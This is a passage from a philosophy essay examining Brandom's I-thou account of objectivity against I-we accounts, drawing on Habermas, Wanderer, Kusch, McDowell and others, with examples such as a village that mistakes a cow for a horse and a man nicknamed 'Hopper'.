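### The first-person versions

"Everyone" includes the person considering the question, so Brandom also has to defeat two principles about her. With I(p) for "I claim that p", they are:

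p → I(p): if p, then I claim that p;

I(p) → p: if I claim that p, then p.

If these held, each scorekeeper would be all-knowing and infallible from her own perspective, and her local privilege would be hard to distinguish from global privilege.

The two principles are harder to refute because a speaker can't comfortably assert a counterexample. If Sam says "the penny is steel, but I don't claim that it is", he makes the second half false by saying the first. If he says "I claim that it's steel, but it isn't", he takes back what he has just said he claims. G. E. Moore made sentences of this kind famous. Whenever Sam commits himself to the penny being steel, he also claims that it is. If entailment were only a matter of which commitments come together, both principles would appear to hold.

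Incompatibility gives a different result. "I have never made a claim about this penny" is incompatible with Sam's claiming that the penny is steel. But it is no evidence about the metal, which would be the same if Sam had never learned to talk. Conversely, "the penny is copper" is incompatible with its being steel but not with Sam's claiming that it is steel. To find out what he claims, one has to listen to him rather than test the penny. The man whose therapist persuaded him that he has always believed his brother to be a cheat might even say, "I believe he's a cheat, but he isn't one," which is odd but may be true.

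However, once Sam says that the penny is steel, he can hardly be entitled to add that he has never made a claim about it. Taken literally, Brandom's definition then seems to make these two claims incompatible after all, at least for Sam. Brandom needs to distinguish a conflict between the contents of two claims from a conflict between one claim and the act of making the other.

The natural way to show that the two claims are compatible is to bring in another person. Ruth can say without awkwardness that the penny is steel and that Sam has never made a claim about it, and what she says about Sam is what he would say about himself using "I". The conflict therefore arises because Sam is the speaker, not because the claims are incompatible. If this is right, it supports the I-thou account, because a second perspective is needed to show their compatibility.

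### What the proofs leave open

Brandom admits that passing this test is only a fairly weak necessary condition for objectivity. An account fails to explain objectivity if it implies that whatever everyone agrees on is true, but an account without that implication may still fail in other ways.

The claim about the scrape marks refutes the principle that whatever everyone claims is true, since one exception is enough. But the claim is also very unusual, and it is an exception because it is about what people claim. An I-we theorist could exclude claims of that sort and keep the principle for the rest. She could then still maintain that if every villager calls the animal a horse, it is one.

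Brandom's proof can't refute a theorist who defines being a horse by what people agree to call a horse, because it has to assume something she denies. To answer her, Brandom needs an ordinary counterexample, and the obvious one seems to be that "it's a cow" is incompatible with "it's a horse" but not with "everyone claims that it's a horse". Almost anybody would accept this, but she would not, since on her view universal agreement that the animal is a horse rules out its being a cow.

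How people behave is better evidence against her. When Tjio and Levan published their count of human chromosomes, biologists took it as evidence against there being 48, but not as evidence that nobody had believed there were 48. People treat the number of chromosomes and what biologists believed about it as separate questions, and they did so before any philosopher proved they were entitled to.

An I-we theorist can also accept this but explain it differently. Two claims can differ in meaning even when people may assert them in exactly the same circumstances. For example, a farmer may say "it will rain tomorrow" and "I expect rain tomorrow" on exactly the same grounds. But the two sentences differ in meaning, since "if it rains tomorrow, the field will flood" may be true when "if I expect rain tomorrow, the field will flood" is false, because his expectations don't cause floods.

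A community can also distinguish between what is correct and what everyone accepts. The villagers may all treat horns and a moo as counting against "it is a horse" but not against "everyone calls it a horse". Their shared practice would then settle what counts against each claim, but not which animals are horses. The definition of incompatibility does not require an "I" and a "thou" to settle what counts against what. The proofs therefore count against Wright's 1980 view, which came close to identifying correctness with agreement, but not against Kripke's account, which uses agreement only to explain what people may assert.

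Does Brandom's own account do better in the hardest cases? Suppose the village burns down on the dark night, killing the cow and all the villagers, and nobody ever suspects that the animal wasn't a horse. Brandom locates the difference between what is correct and what people take to be correct within each perspective, but this was not a mistake from any villager's perspective. The villagers were wrong because the animal was a cow, and whoever says so is keeping score on them from her own perspective.

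Brandom can explain what it is to *count* everyone as wrong, but the facts about the cow make them wrong. A careful I-we theorist could say the same. The I-thou account still has a modest advantage, because it gives the villagers' agreement no authority that those facts would have to override.

### Kusch's defence

The philosopher Martin Kusch, who holds that people can follow rules only as members of a group, thinks McDowell's comparison between a community and a lone speaker fails. He relies on Summerfield's point that each member can be wrong even if the whole group can't. How things seem to one member may differ from what the others accept, but a lone speaker has nothing to compare her impressions with.

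Simon Blackburn suggests that if members of a group can check one another, so can the successive selves of one individual, with Tuesday's self correcting Monday's. Kusch answers that the two cases are very different. Your family can browbeat you, surprise you with an argument and refuse to let the matter drop. Monday's self can't answer back, so Tuesday's always gets its way. This strengthens the case that the assessor must be someone other than the speaker, but doesn't settle it, since someone who rereads an old notebook may well find an argument she had forgotten and change her mind.

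These replies answer McDowell's charge about meaning better than his charge about common sense. They suggest that a community can have norms as long as its members can differ with one another and argue about it. They don't explain how nearly all biologists could have been wrong about chromosomes at once. In fact, Kusch's point about the present self also applies to a unanimous village, since nobody there is arguing for "cow".

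Kusch also denies that people first fix what a rule requires and then apply it. His example is a rule he and his wife have to go running in the morning. When they introduced it, they had not thought about visiting relatives, hangovers or Olympic broadcasts from Australia. As they deal with each of these, the rule gains content. If both of them decide that a hangover is an excuse, it seems strange to insist that they have misunderstood their own rule.

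This is convincing for the running rule. But suppose that at the end of the week they both think they have kept it, because they have forgotten that they slept in on Tuesday. They are wrong, even though nobody else's agreement could matter, because they can decide together what counts as an excuse but not whether they ran on Tuesday.

### Neckties and nicknames

Communal error is therefore possible even where a community makes the rules. Every driver in a town may break the speed limit for years without anyone noticing, because the sign has fallen down. Likewise, everyone may regard a couple as married when their ceremony was invalid because the registrar had no licence. Kusch compares knowledge to marriage and money, as a status that communities confer. But when a community confers a status according to a rule, everyone can still be wrong about who meets the rule's conditions.

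Etiquette leaves less room for everyone to be wrong, because there may be no written law or licence behind it. As Haugeland accepted, whatever greeting everybody takes to be proper is proper. If everyone takes five seconds to be proper, it seems to follow that nine seconds is not. An I-we account fits such cases well. Brandom's proofs don't conflict with this, since they show only that, for some claims, agreement does not entail truth.

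Even so, people can all be wrong about etiquette if it depends on attitudes that they misjudge. Suppose that every employee of a bank wears a necktie because he thinks his colleagues and customers expect one, when none of them cares any more. The norm has lapsed without anyone noticing if it consists in what people expect of one another, but it is still in force if it consists in what they do and let pass. It is therefore hard to say whether the employees are wrong about the norm, though they are clearly all wrong about what others expect.

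It is even harder to say whether everyone can be wrong about what counts as an insult. Suppose that a century ago everyone in a village called a man with a limp "Hopper". Nobody thought it an insult, and he answered to it cheerfully. A historian who reads the villagers' letters now may say that the name demeaned him all along. She might point out that they never asked "Hopper" to speak at meetings, and that they joked about his limp when he applied for work. If so, they were wrong about something that a careful observer could have noticed at the time. But if they treated him like everyone else, and the historian objects only because such nicknames are offensive today, it is much less clear that they made a mistake.

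On an I-thou account, the historian can judge that the whole village was wrong to think "Hopper" was not an insult. A villager who could read her book might think that she had misunderstood the joke, and each would have to answer the other's reasons. On an I-we account that goes by the village's own judgement, "Hopper" was not an insult there and could become one only if the village changed its mind.

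Suppose the schoolteacher was the first person to call the nickname an insult. On this I-we account, she was misusing the word "insult" until enough of her neighbours agreed with her. But if they agreed because she had shown them how people treated the man, they would probably say that she had been right from the start, not that the nickname became insulting once most of them agreed.

But some words do become insulting. If the villagers had used "Hopper" fondly for years, and then a gang of boys began to shout it at him in the street, the name could become an insult without anyone having been wrong before. To find out whether it had become an insult or had always been one, the neighbours would have to look at how people had treated him, not at how many of them now objected to the name.

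## Whether scorekeeping involves a second person

Suppose the schoolteacher had kept her opinion of the nickname to herself, and had only written in her diary each evening which of her neighbours had called the man "Hopper", and that they were wrong to think it harmless. She would have been keeping score on them, but none of them would have had anything to answer. If she had instead said to the blacksmith, "No, that's an insult," he could have apologised, defended himself or told her to mind her own business. If he had heard her and gone on hammering, she could fairly have taken that as a refusal to answer.

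The teacher makes the same judgement in both cases, and Brandom's account explains what making that judgement involves. It is less clear that the account explains what happens between her and the blacksmith. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas raised this problem in a 2000 essay on *Making It Explicit*, and Brandom replied in the same issue of the journal. According to Steinberger's *Habermas, Brandom and the Politics of Pragmatism* (2022), much of the later literature on their exchange concerns this point.

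### Habermas's objection

Habermas admired Brandom's book but thought it had no real place for the second person. In a passage Brandom quotes, he complains that it treats the interpreter of an utterance as a public that assesses the speaker, rather than as "an addressee who is expected to give the speaker an answer". On Brandom's account, every exchange begins when someone attributes a commitment to the speaker, which an observer can do without taking part.

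Habermas illustrates this with Brandom's own example of the prosecutor and the defence attorney. The judges and jurors are in a sense keeping score, since they decide who has made which points. But during the argument only the two lawyers have to respond to each other. A juror who thinks the prosecutor has gone wrong can note it silently, whereas the defence attorney has to object. To Habermas, Brandom's scorekeeper seems more like the juror.

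According to Habermas, someone who makes an assertion demands a yes or no from the listener, or at least expects a reaction that can count as an answer. The answer creates obligations for both of them. If Ruth tells Sam that the bridge is closed and he says "yes, I saw", they can plan their route accordingly, and he can't complain later that she never checked with him. Habermas thinks the whole point of communicating in language is to reach this sort of mutual understanding. He therefore thinks it is a mistake for a theory to start with people assessing one another and add conversation later.

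### Brandom's reply

Brandom calls Habermas's description "on the whole a fair characterization", but he says it leaves out that people in his model challenge one another, as Sam did when he told Ruth that pennies from 2005 are steel. It also leaves out that the relation between speaker and scorekeeper is symmetrical. The Constable and the Inspector each make claims and assess the other's, while a juror makes no claims during the trial for the lawyers to assess. Brandom gives a similar answer to the complaint that he neglects the difference between participants and observers. Attributing a commitment means taking an observer's attitude, and acknowledging one means taking a participant's, so the difference is central to his account.

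He also thinks he could describe mutual understanding if he needed to. It requires one person's *de re* report of a claim to come to match the other's *de dicto* report of it. Suppose the Constable learns that the man in the courtyard was the Croaker. He will then describe the man he had been talking about just as the Inspector does. If both of them know this, they share an understanding and know that they share it.

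But people can do a great deal together without getting that far. Brandom compares people in a conversation to ballroom dancers rather than soldiers marching in step. At any moment one dancer leads and the other follows, and one steps forward as the other steps back. Coordinating these different movements makes up the single dance they share. In the same way, the Constable and the Inspector could search the village together while disagreeing about whom they had seen. Brandom adds that we can specify what such people share only by referring to their different perspectives on it.

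The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a shared project requires identical beliefs. Habermas may have trouble with that requirement. Kevin Scharp argues in *Communication and content* (2003) that if what people mean depends on their other beliefs, this threatens communication on Habermas's theory as well as Brandom's. He also argues that Habermas has to let the standard for successful communication vary with context.

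The comparison with dancing is less helpful as an answer to Habermas's complaint that scorekeepers, like observers, don't have to respond to each other. Dancing requires each partner to respond to what the other does, so two people who only watched each other from opposite sides of a ballroom would not be dancing together, even if each accurately predicted the other's steps.

Brandom's main disagreement with Habermas is that he denies language as a whole is *for* anything, including mutual understanding. Language serves many functions, and some of them may explain why humans evolved to have it. But once people could talk, they could form aims that no creature had been able to form before, such as repealing a tax or proving a theorem. If language had to be for something, Brandom says, it would be for making us rational and able to have such aims, and nobody could have wanted that before there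 was language.

He also refuses to explain assertion by what speakers intend or expect. He grants that people often, perhaps usually, speak expecting an answer. But he thinks we can understand what it is to expect or intend something only in the context of a practice that already includes assertion, so explaining assertion by expectations would be circular. He therefore describes a simpler practice first and adds speaking in order to get an answer afterwards. He accepts the strong claim that follows, that there could be people who make assertions and draw inferences although none of them ever speaks intending to get a reply or reach agreement.

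This deals with Habermas's objection as he states it, in terms of expectations, but the objection doesn't depend on them. Even if the schoolteacher is sure that the blacksmith will not reply, the blacksmith may still owe her a reply. What he owes her is a matter of commitment and responsibility, the notions Brandom starts from.

### Scoring a challenge and making one

Jeremy Wanderer first developed the objection in this form in *Brandom's Challenges*, starting from Brandom's remark that challenges don't fit Habermas's description. Wanderer points out that *Making It Explicit* never describes one person challenging another. Its example has three people, and the explanation depends entirely on what the third does.

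Suppose Ruth tells Sam that a penny is copper, and the next day a coin dealer tells him that it is steel. Sam stops treating Ruth as entitled to her claim until she defends it, so on his score the dealer has successfully challenged her. But the dealer may never have heard of Ruth, and she may not know that anyone disagrees with her.

Ruth has a duty to answer challenges, and she can fail in it by giving a bad defence or by saying nothing. If the dealer has spoken only to Sam, however, her silence is not a failure to do anything. It becomes one when the dealer says to her "that's steel, you know", and she understands that he is talking to her. Wanderer says that from then on she can reject the challenge but can no longer simply ignore it. (He allows that someone might ignore a mere request for reasons, which implies no doubt about what she said.)

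Treating one claim as a challenge to another is therefore different from challenging someone, even if the resulting scores are identical. The teacher treats one claim as a challenge to another when she writes in her diary, and she challenges the blacksmith when she speaks to him.

In this essay Wanderer treated the gap as one that Brandom could fill. The main aim of *Making It Explicit* is to explain how words get their meaning, and comparing the scores before and after a challenge may be enough for that. Brandom could then either give up the phrase "I-thou" as unfortunate or, as Wanderer recommended, add an account of address to justify it.

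He even suggested, more tentatively, that every assertion addresses whoever comes across it. This would help explain why people feel insulted when others do not take their word for something. If Ruth says that the train leaves at seven and Sam believes it only after checking the timetable, he believes what she said without believing *her*.

### From "I" to "you"

Wanderer is less conciliatory in a later paper, *An I without a You?*, where he asks whether a language could let people say "I" but not "you". Brandom discusses "I" at length and hardly mentions "you". On Brandom's account, "I" lets a speaker express that she acknowledges a commitment, as Wanderer's pilot does, and this doesn't involve anyone she is talking to. So Brandom seems to allow an "I" without a "you", but Wanderer argues that his own view of assertion rules it out.

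The argument starts from two ways to call an assertion into question. In a *query*, someone asks for an explanation without necessarily disagreeing. In a *counterchallenge*, someone contradicts the speaker to his face, for example by saying "No, it isn't." Wanderer imagines people who can make assertions and queries but not counterchallenges. They can learn from one another, and someone who notices that she has contradicted herself will give up one of her claims. But if Ruth says the penny is copper and Sam says it is steel, neither can directly get the other to reconsider. Sam can only try to draw Ruth into contradicting herself and hope that she notices.

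In such a community, all criticism would take place within individuals. Wanderer thinks its members would not really be giving and asking for reasons. They could not even accept one another's word the way we do. It is reasonable to defer to someone on subjects one knows nothing about partly because one can contradict her on others. Without that possibility, her authority would be an alien force.

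Counterchallenges are therefore essential, but Wanderer argues that attributing and acknowledging commitments do not together amount to a counterchallenge. If Ruth looks at the dispute as a neutral scorekeeper would, giving no special weight to her own view, she finds two incompatible claims that cancel each other's default entitlement, which leaves an impasse. If she looks at it from the standpoint of her own commitment, Sam is simply wrong, and she can dismiss what he says. Either way she has no reason to answer him. It doesn't help to add that each knows the other disagrees, and knows that the other knows, since this only puts more entries in the score.

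Wanderer concludes that a counterchallenge is a single act that takes two people, both of whom recognise their part in it. He calls such acts intentional transactions, and his main example is giving. When Eve gives Adam a fruit, her giving and his receiving are one event under two descriptions, and it does not happen unless both of them understand what they are doing. Hiding is not an intentional transaction because a person can hide alone. Tickling takes two people, but it is not one either because the person being tickled can be asleep. When Sam counterchallenges Ruth, she has to recognise that he is doing so and respond by defending her claim, withdrawing it, referring him to someone else, or rejecting his challenge.

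The last step is to ask which pronouns could express a challenge. Using "I" and "he", one can only report two people's commitments, which leads back to impasse or dismissal. Wanderer takes several uses of "we" from the philosopher Matthias Haase. "We are voting Republican" can be true of each voter separately. "We are dancing the foxtrot" describes something people do together, but the partners are not opposing each other, so Brandom's dancers would be a poor model for a challenge even if they do respond to each other. "We are playing tennis against each other" involves opposition, but a tennis match is a series of transactions, each calling for another in return, so it presupposes what it was supposed to explain. That leaves "I" and "you", as in "I am challenging you" and "you are challenging me".

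Wanderer does not conclude that every assertion is a transaction, which is more cautious than his earlier suggestion. Someone who puts up a sign saying that the bridge is closed allows anyone to repeat the claim, and need not be addressing anyone in particular. But to take responsibility for what the sign says, she has to understand that a reader could find her and tell her she is wrong.

The step about dismissal is the least convincing. Ruth may have good reason to take Sam's opinion seriously even if he never addresses her. If she knows that he is usually right about coins, his belief that the penny is steel is evidence that it is, and it would be equally good evidence if she read it in his diary. Similarly, people change their minds about the weather after reading a barometer, without anyone challenging them. A community of pure scorekeepers could therefore learn more from disagreement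 than Wanderer suggests.

Sam and Ruth could not hold each other to their claims. Sam could judge that Ruth ought to defend what she had said, but he could not call on her to do it. This matters more for Brandom's theory than it might for most theories of belief, because he explains assertion partly as taking on a responsibility to give reasons. That would be an odd responsibility if nobody could ever call on the speaker to fulfil it.

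### Speech acts that bind particular people

The philosophers Kukla and Lance put address at the centre of their theory of language. Wanderer reports that in a talk in 2004 they took a harsher view of Brandom than his own, on which the second-person relation plays no essential role in *Making It Explicit* and the book is worse for it. Their own book, *'Yo!' and 'Lo!'* (2009), sorts speech acts by who is in a position to perform them and whose position they change. Hanna (2009), in *'Yo!' and 'Lo!'*, a review that shares the book's title, sets out the four possibilities:

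| Speech act | Who may perform it | Whose position it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Asserting that something is so | anyone | everyone's |
| Naming a child or a building | particular people | everyone's |
| Telling someone that she ought to do her duty | anyone | a particular person's |
| Ordering, promising, inviting or reproaching | particular people | particular people's |

Philosophers of language have mostly studied the first row, and Kukla and Lance deny that it is more basic than the others. The schoolteacher's diary entry belongs there. If it is true that "Hopper" is an insult, anyone who opens the diary can learn this, and it concerns the blacksmith no more than anyone else. Her reproach to him belongs in the last row. Someone who overhears it may learn that the name is an insult, but does not owe her an apology or a defence. A scorekeeper would capture this difference only by recording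 whom she addressed as well as what she said.

Kukla and Lance go further and hold that nobody could speak a language without being able to call on others ("Yo!") and to draw attention to what is there ("Lo!"). They hope that this will also help to explain how language answers to an objective world. On their view, the cry "A rabbit!" expresses an observation and can support the belief that there is a rabbit, though it does not rest on that belief. Hanna objects that a cry can support a belief only if it already has conceptual content, and that it then depends on the language it was supposed to connect to the world. Whatever the merits of that objection, people who can address one another can still all be wrong, as the villagers would have been if they had called "A horse!" to one another all night about an animal that was in fact a cow.

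### The account and its name

Many recent philosophers describe their work as second-personal, and *The Second Person* (2025) objects that the phrase has come to dominate the concept. The term "I-thou" causes some of the same trouble, since most readers will not expect "thou" to name a perspective. Habermas's objection succeeds as a complaint about the name, and Brandom more or less concedes it.

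The I-thou account could be renamed without changing its main claim against I-we accounts, which is that no perspective has global privilege. The example of the Constable and the Inspector supports this claim whether or not they owe each other an answer. The schoolteacher, too, could have been right about the whole village without speaking to anyone about it.

The missing element doesn't support an I-we account either. The blacksmith owes his reply to the teacher, not to the village. Even if people talk in order to reach an understanding, as Habermas thinks, it doesn't follow that whatever they agree on is correct, so his view is not as close to an I-we view as it may seem. Agreement has no special role in Wanderer's version, since the blacksmith answers the teacher just as fully by telling her why she is mistaken.

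However, the objection does show that Brandom's description of assertion is incomplete. Barbara Fultner defends him in *Inferentialism and communicative action* (2002) on the ground that his speakers inherit one another's entitlements and have to justify their claims when challenged. This is true, and the gap matters because Brandom relies on the duty to answer a challenge but describes challenges only as they appear to a person keeping score. An account of how speakers address one another would fill the gap without giving any group authority over what is correct, and it would better justify his use of the word "thou".

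If the five people who disagreed about a remark had only written their verdicts on slips of paper and gone home, whoever collected the slips could still have kept score on all of them. None of the five would have owed the others anything. But one of them gave the others a reason for her verdict, and although they can still outvote her, that alone would not answer her.

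## What two people must already share

Before the other four could weigh her reason, they had to understand it. When she spoke of people choosing a cruel nickname, they took "cruel" and "nickname" to mean what they would have meant by those words. They also took her to be someone whose objections count, unlike a parrot repeating the same words. An I-thou account describes what people do with a reason once they have understood it. An I-we theorist may reply that the four could understand it only if they already belonged to a community, so the "we" comes first.

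### The same sounds, the same claim

When Ruth says that a penny is copper and Tom repeats it, he relies on her entitlement to the claim. This works only if his sentence makes the same claim as hers. If Tom called anything reddish "copper", Ruth's knowledge of metals would not support what he said. Scorekeepers must therefore treat some sounds as repetitions of others, even in *de re* reports, which replace only part of a sentence.

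Davidson denied that people need a common language to communicate. In *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986) he discussed speakers like Mrs Malaprop, a character in an eighteenth-century comedy, who calls a man "the very pineapple of politeness". Her hearers realise that she means "pinnacle". Davidson distinguished between a hearer's prior theory, which the hearer expects to use to interpret a speaker, and the passing theory, which the hearer uses on the occasion. Communication succeeds if speaker and hearer share the passing theory, even if they had no rules in common beforehand.

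Mrs Malaprop's hearers can work out what she means by "pineapple of politeness" because they know the word "pinnacle", know that it sounds like "pineapple", and understand "politeness". Gauker (2025) objects more generally that Davidson never confronts the nature of basic linguistic communication, because he wrongly assumes that languages are not essentially shared. Davidson could reply that a shipwrecked sailor and an islander can learn to trade fish without a word in common, but both could already talk, and each knew what it is to name a thing or ask for it.

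Two people can share a language without belonging to a single group that shares it. A few centuries ago, a traveller walking from the Dutch coast to Vienna would have passed through a long series of villages. People in each village could understand those in the next, but people from the two ends could not have understood each other. Neighbours had enough in common to keep score on one another, but the people along the road had no single language in common, and no obvious boundary separated one community from the next.

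### Learning from people who can already talk

Unlike the sailor, a child whose parent says "no, that's blue" has no language of her own in which to wonder whether the parent is right. She has to join a practice that existed before she did, and for some time other people treat her noises as claims although she can't really make any yet.

Brandom maintains in *Making It Explicit* that the distinction between "I" and "we" presupposes the one between "I" and "thou". A good argument for this is that if no one attributed or acknowledged commitments, a community would be only a collection of people, like everyone born on a Tuesday.

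These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the I-we theorist explains what a person needs to become a speaker, while Brandom describes what a community of speakers consists of. Similarly, a customer can pay a baker with a coin only because the baker expects other people to accept it, so even a sale between two people depends on many others. Yet the circulation of money consists entirely of particular people paying one another.

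If every speaker had to learn from earlier speakers, though, nobody could have been the first. A case from Nicaragua suggests how a language can begin. From the late 1970s, new schools in Managua brought together deaf children who shared no sign language, and nobody there taught them one. The children started with the gestures they had used at home and within a few years created a new language, which younger pupils then developed further. Deaf people who stayed at home, without other deaf people to sign to, did not develop a full language.

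This partly supports both sides. The children needed one another, and probably more than one partner each, but not an existing community of signers. They already had a lot in common, since they all knew about meals, buses, quarrels and being told off.

### A familiar world

Koo (2005), in *Practice and Sociality*, argues that scorekeeping depends on a familiarity of this kind. He criticises Brandom together with Philip Pettit, who also explains rule-following by what individuals do with one another. On Pettit's account, a person extends a rule from examples as she is inclined to. If her answer differs from someone else's, or from her own earlier answer, she looks for something in the circumstances that could have misled one of them. The rule she is following is the one that fits her inclinations in circumstances that survive this kind of negotiation. (Pettit allows that somebody might in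 principle negotiate only with her own past selves.)

Koo thinks both accounts start too late. Someone who gives a talk at a colloquium has to know what speakers and audiences do, what the microphone is for and when to stop. Koo draws on Heidegger and the social theorist Theodore Schatzki to argue that people and things already make sense together in such a setting before anyone assesses anyone. The chairs face the lectern, so a newcomer can see where to sit. A hostile question from the audience challenges the speaker, but the same words shouted through the window would just be a disturbance.

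For Koo, the background and people's activities depend on each other. The activities make sense only if the background is available, and the background is only a possibility until people carry on those activities. He calls his criticism moderate, and concludes that I-thou relations are one important aspect of human social life but not the most basic one.

Brandom could answer that somebody arranged the chairs, and that earlier scorekeepers largely made the familiar world. Those people also grew up in a familiar world, so this answer doesn't show that scorekeeping came first. But it does make it hard to see the world as more basic than what people do in it. Knowing how a colloquium works also doesn't settle whether the talk was any good, so if this shared background is a "we", it doesn't settle such judgments.

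### McDowell's "we"

McDowell, who according to Koo has expressed sympathy for this line of criticism, offers the clearest account of such a "we". In *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*, he says that "a capacity for a meeting of minds" holds a linguistic community together, not similarities in behaviour. The child told to fetch the green cup has this capacity. A visitor who knows no English would hear only sounds and would have to guess their meaning from what happened next. Belonging to the community means being able to hear what the others are saying. Membership does not require a vote or a joint commitment of the kind Gilbert describes.

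A "we" like this can be basic without being infallible. When the villagers called the cow a horse on the dark night, they understood one another. What they said was false because they all meant *horse* by "horse", and they could all make the same mistake only because they shared that understanding of the word. So McDowell can agree with the I-we theorist that a person needs a community to mean anything, and with Brandom that the community has no authority to make its judgements true.

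In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell adds that a language stores what earlier generations learned about what is a reason for what. A child who grows up speaking it acquires this understanding along with the words, but also inherits an obligation to think critically about it. The schoolteacher who decided that "Hopper" was an insult had learned the word "insult" from the same village that thought the nickname harmless, so she was using one part of her inheritance to criticise another.

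I find this the most convincing of the positions that give a "we" a basic role, but McDowell's description leaves open how far people can disagree before their minds no longer meet. The five people who disagree about a remark may share an understanding of "insult" and apply it differently, or they may understand the word differently.

### Who counts as an assessor

Scorekeepers also have to decide whom to keep score on. Fossen, in *Politicizing Brandom's Pragmatism*, imagines a ritual in which people attribute beliefs to bricks. On Brandom's account, it is a normative question whether the bricks take part in the practice or are only used in it, and anyone who answers it does so from some perspective. Reichold (2014), in *What is it like to be a discursive being?*, argues that scorekeepers must also be able to tell one another apart in space and time, a requirement Brandom does not make explicit.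 If Ruth and her sister shared an email account and never signed their messages, Sam could not tell whether one woman had contradicted herself or two had disagreed.

Membership is a difficulty for Brandom as well as for I-we accounts. He offers an answer in his later work, at greatest length in *A Spirit of Trust* (2019), a book on the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. To *recognise* someone, in the sense Brandom takes from Hegel, is to treat her as able to take on commitments and as having the authority to hold others to theirs. She has this standing when the people she recognises also recognise her, so she can't acquire it just by claiming it.

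Brandom compares this with being a good chess player. A player can choose whose opinion of her game matters to her, but she can't choose what that opinion is. If she respects the opinion of anyone who knows the moves, she will probably count as good. If she respects only grandmasters, she may not.

On this view, communities are made of relations of recognition. If recognition is symmetric, then whenever a recognises b, b recognises a. If it is also transitive, then whenever a recognises b and b recognises c, a recognises c. Brandom expects transitivity because granting someone authority includes granting her some authority over who else has it. Given both properties, if Ruth recognises Sam, then Sam recognises Ruth by symmetry, and Ruth recognises herself by transitivity. She therefore comes to count as an assessor in her own eyes through someone else.

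The same two properties also divide people into groups in which everyone recognises every member and nobody else. In this precise sense, a "we" can be built out of pairs, without a communal verdict or defining membership in advance.

In practice, recognition is not always transitive. Ruth may accept her doctor's authority on illness, and the doctor may accept a homeopath's, but Ruth does not have to accept the homeopath's. People's circles of recognition therefore overlap, and there may be no answer to which community Ruth belongs to. An I-thou account can accommodate this, since Ruth can still keep track of the doctor's commitments and entitlements. It is a bigger problem for a theory that needs one community to settle what is correct.

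Brandom also uses recognition to explain how people can depend on a practice older than themselves. His model is a common-law judge, who must justify her ruling by past decisions but has some say over which ones matter and what they imply. Later judges will decide in turn whether to treat her ruling as a precedent. A child who learns the word "insult" likewise takes over a history of uses, extends it to new remarks, and leaves her own uses for others to follow or reject. If she misinterprets the earlier uses, speakers who have died can't object, so later speakers have to.

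### The queen's shilling

People often hold others responsible without letting them answer. Brandom himself describes such a practice in *Making It Explicit*, using a version of eighteenth-century British recruiting that he calls simplified and artificial. A man who took "the queen's shilling" from a recruiting officer joined the army by doing so. Officially, the coin replaced a signature because many recruits could not write. In practice, disguised officers offered it in taverns to men who had spent all their own money on drink. The men learned that they had enlisted when they sobered up.

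Brandom uses the story to show that someone can undertake a commitment without realising it. The philosopher Robert Pippin, whom Fossen quotes, finds the story disturbing. Most people would say the man was not really committed, whatever the army thought, but Brandom seems to let any existing practice bind whoever gets caught up in it.

Fossen replies that people also keep score on what a practice requires and whether it really binds anyone. He calls a practice *farcical* if people act as though it created commitments when, in some scorekeeper's judgement, it does not. Even the officers might admit in private that a drunk who accepts a coin has not agreed to anything. They might still punish him for failing to report, and he would have good reason to expect the punishment, but he would not owe them his service.

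Fossen applies the same reasoning to customs that look arbitrary. Brandom had written that a community cannot be wrong about who is really married, and Fossen responds by citing the controversy over gay marriage. Calling a matter purely conventional grants the community a right to settle it however it likes. Someone may object that the community has no such right, for instance because the convention protects the people who already have power.

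This is a good answer to Pippin, but the recruit must still serve in the army. The officer can have him flogged, even though the recruit's score has no less authority than the officer's. A theory of norms can't change that, but it should distinguish the officer's power from his authority, and the later account helps to do so. In Brandom's reading of Hegel, a master claims authority over others without any responsibility to them, and denies them any authority while holding them responsible. Neither side then has the standing that comes from reciprocal recognition.

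Under the laws of the American South before the Civil War, courts could punish an enslaved woman for a crime but would not let her testify against a white man. Punishing her made sense only if she could answer for what she did. If judges treated her as responsible for her own acts, it is hard to see what reason they had for treating her assessment of his acts as worthless.

The argument has a limit, because slaveholders did recognise one another. A slaveholder who consistently treated people as livestock, and never held them responsible for anything, would not have contradicted himself. Anyone condemning him would have needed other reasons, such as what he was doing to the people he enslaved. Still, the I-thou account has an advantage over an I-we account that goes by the community's verdict. With the latter, we would first have to settle whether enslaved people belonged to the community,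 and the powerful usually had their own answer. On an I-thou account, an enslaved woman who judged that her master had wronged her was already keeping score on him, whether or not he acknowledged it.

### When people never agree

Fossen thinks Brandom's account should lead us to expect people to keep disagreeing even when they have equal power. He compares scorekeeping to the *agon*, the ancient Greek contest in which competitors tried to excel and also disputed what excellence was. The contest would end if one competitor won for good. On this reading, lasting disagreement is part of what keeps people giving reasons.

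Kripke wrote that if people were reduced to a "babble of disagreement", each accusing the others of following the rule wrongly, the practice would have little point. In *Wittgenstein and the Utility of Disagreement*, Pearson (2016) contrasts this view with that of the political philosopher James Tully, who also draws on Wittgenstein. For Tully, disputes over the meaning of key terms are a normal part of democratic politics, and someone who challenges a settled use can show people that they had mistaken one interpretation for the only one.

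Pearson sides mainly with Tully, and explains the difference by distinguishing thick from thin agreement. Arithmetic requires thick agreement, because people have to reach the same results. If customers and grocers regularly got different numbers when counting the same apples, counting would be useless. Ethics and politics need only thin agreement about what sort of consideration can justify a judgement. Pearson follows the American philosopher Stanley Cavell, who held that people can live in the same moral world without agreeing on conclusions. A child may understand the word "good" even if she applies it to different people than her teacher does.

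Kripke could accept much of this, since he requires only that people agree in enough cases, and even thin agreement counts. But his main example, addition, makes it look as though people must agree on answers, and Pearson is right that arithmetic is a poor guide to words like "insult".

Pearson also thinks Tully treats two kinds of dispute as one. Archaeologists who find an unknown symbol don't understand it, so they propose interpretations and compare them. Socialists and neoliberals who read "equality" in their country's constitution each already understand it, but differently. Pearson writes, "Both sides know how to go on, but not together." A mediator who offered them a new definition, as if they were archaeologists, would be supplying an understanding that each side thinks it already has.

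One of his examples, taken from the planning scholar John Forester, is a shelter for battered women on the US east coast. The residents thought it a success when a woman left a violent home, even if she went back the next day, because she had had a place to go, while the staff thought it a success only if she never went back. Race and class also divided the two groups. Residents, staff and board members held retreats where they told one another their stories, which helped them discuss what the shelter was for. Pearson concludes that people who disagree this deeply often need to spend time together, and even eat together, before arguing about definitions will help.

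A single case can't establish that, but it does suggest what the two groups had to share. Staff had to see that "she had somewhere to go that night" was a reason for calling the stay a success, even if they thought it was not enough, but the two groups didn't need the same list of successes. If staff had thought the reason as irrelevant as the colour of the woman's coat, the groups would have been using the same word for different things, and neither could have shown the other to be wrong.

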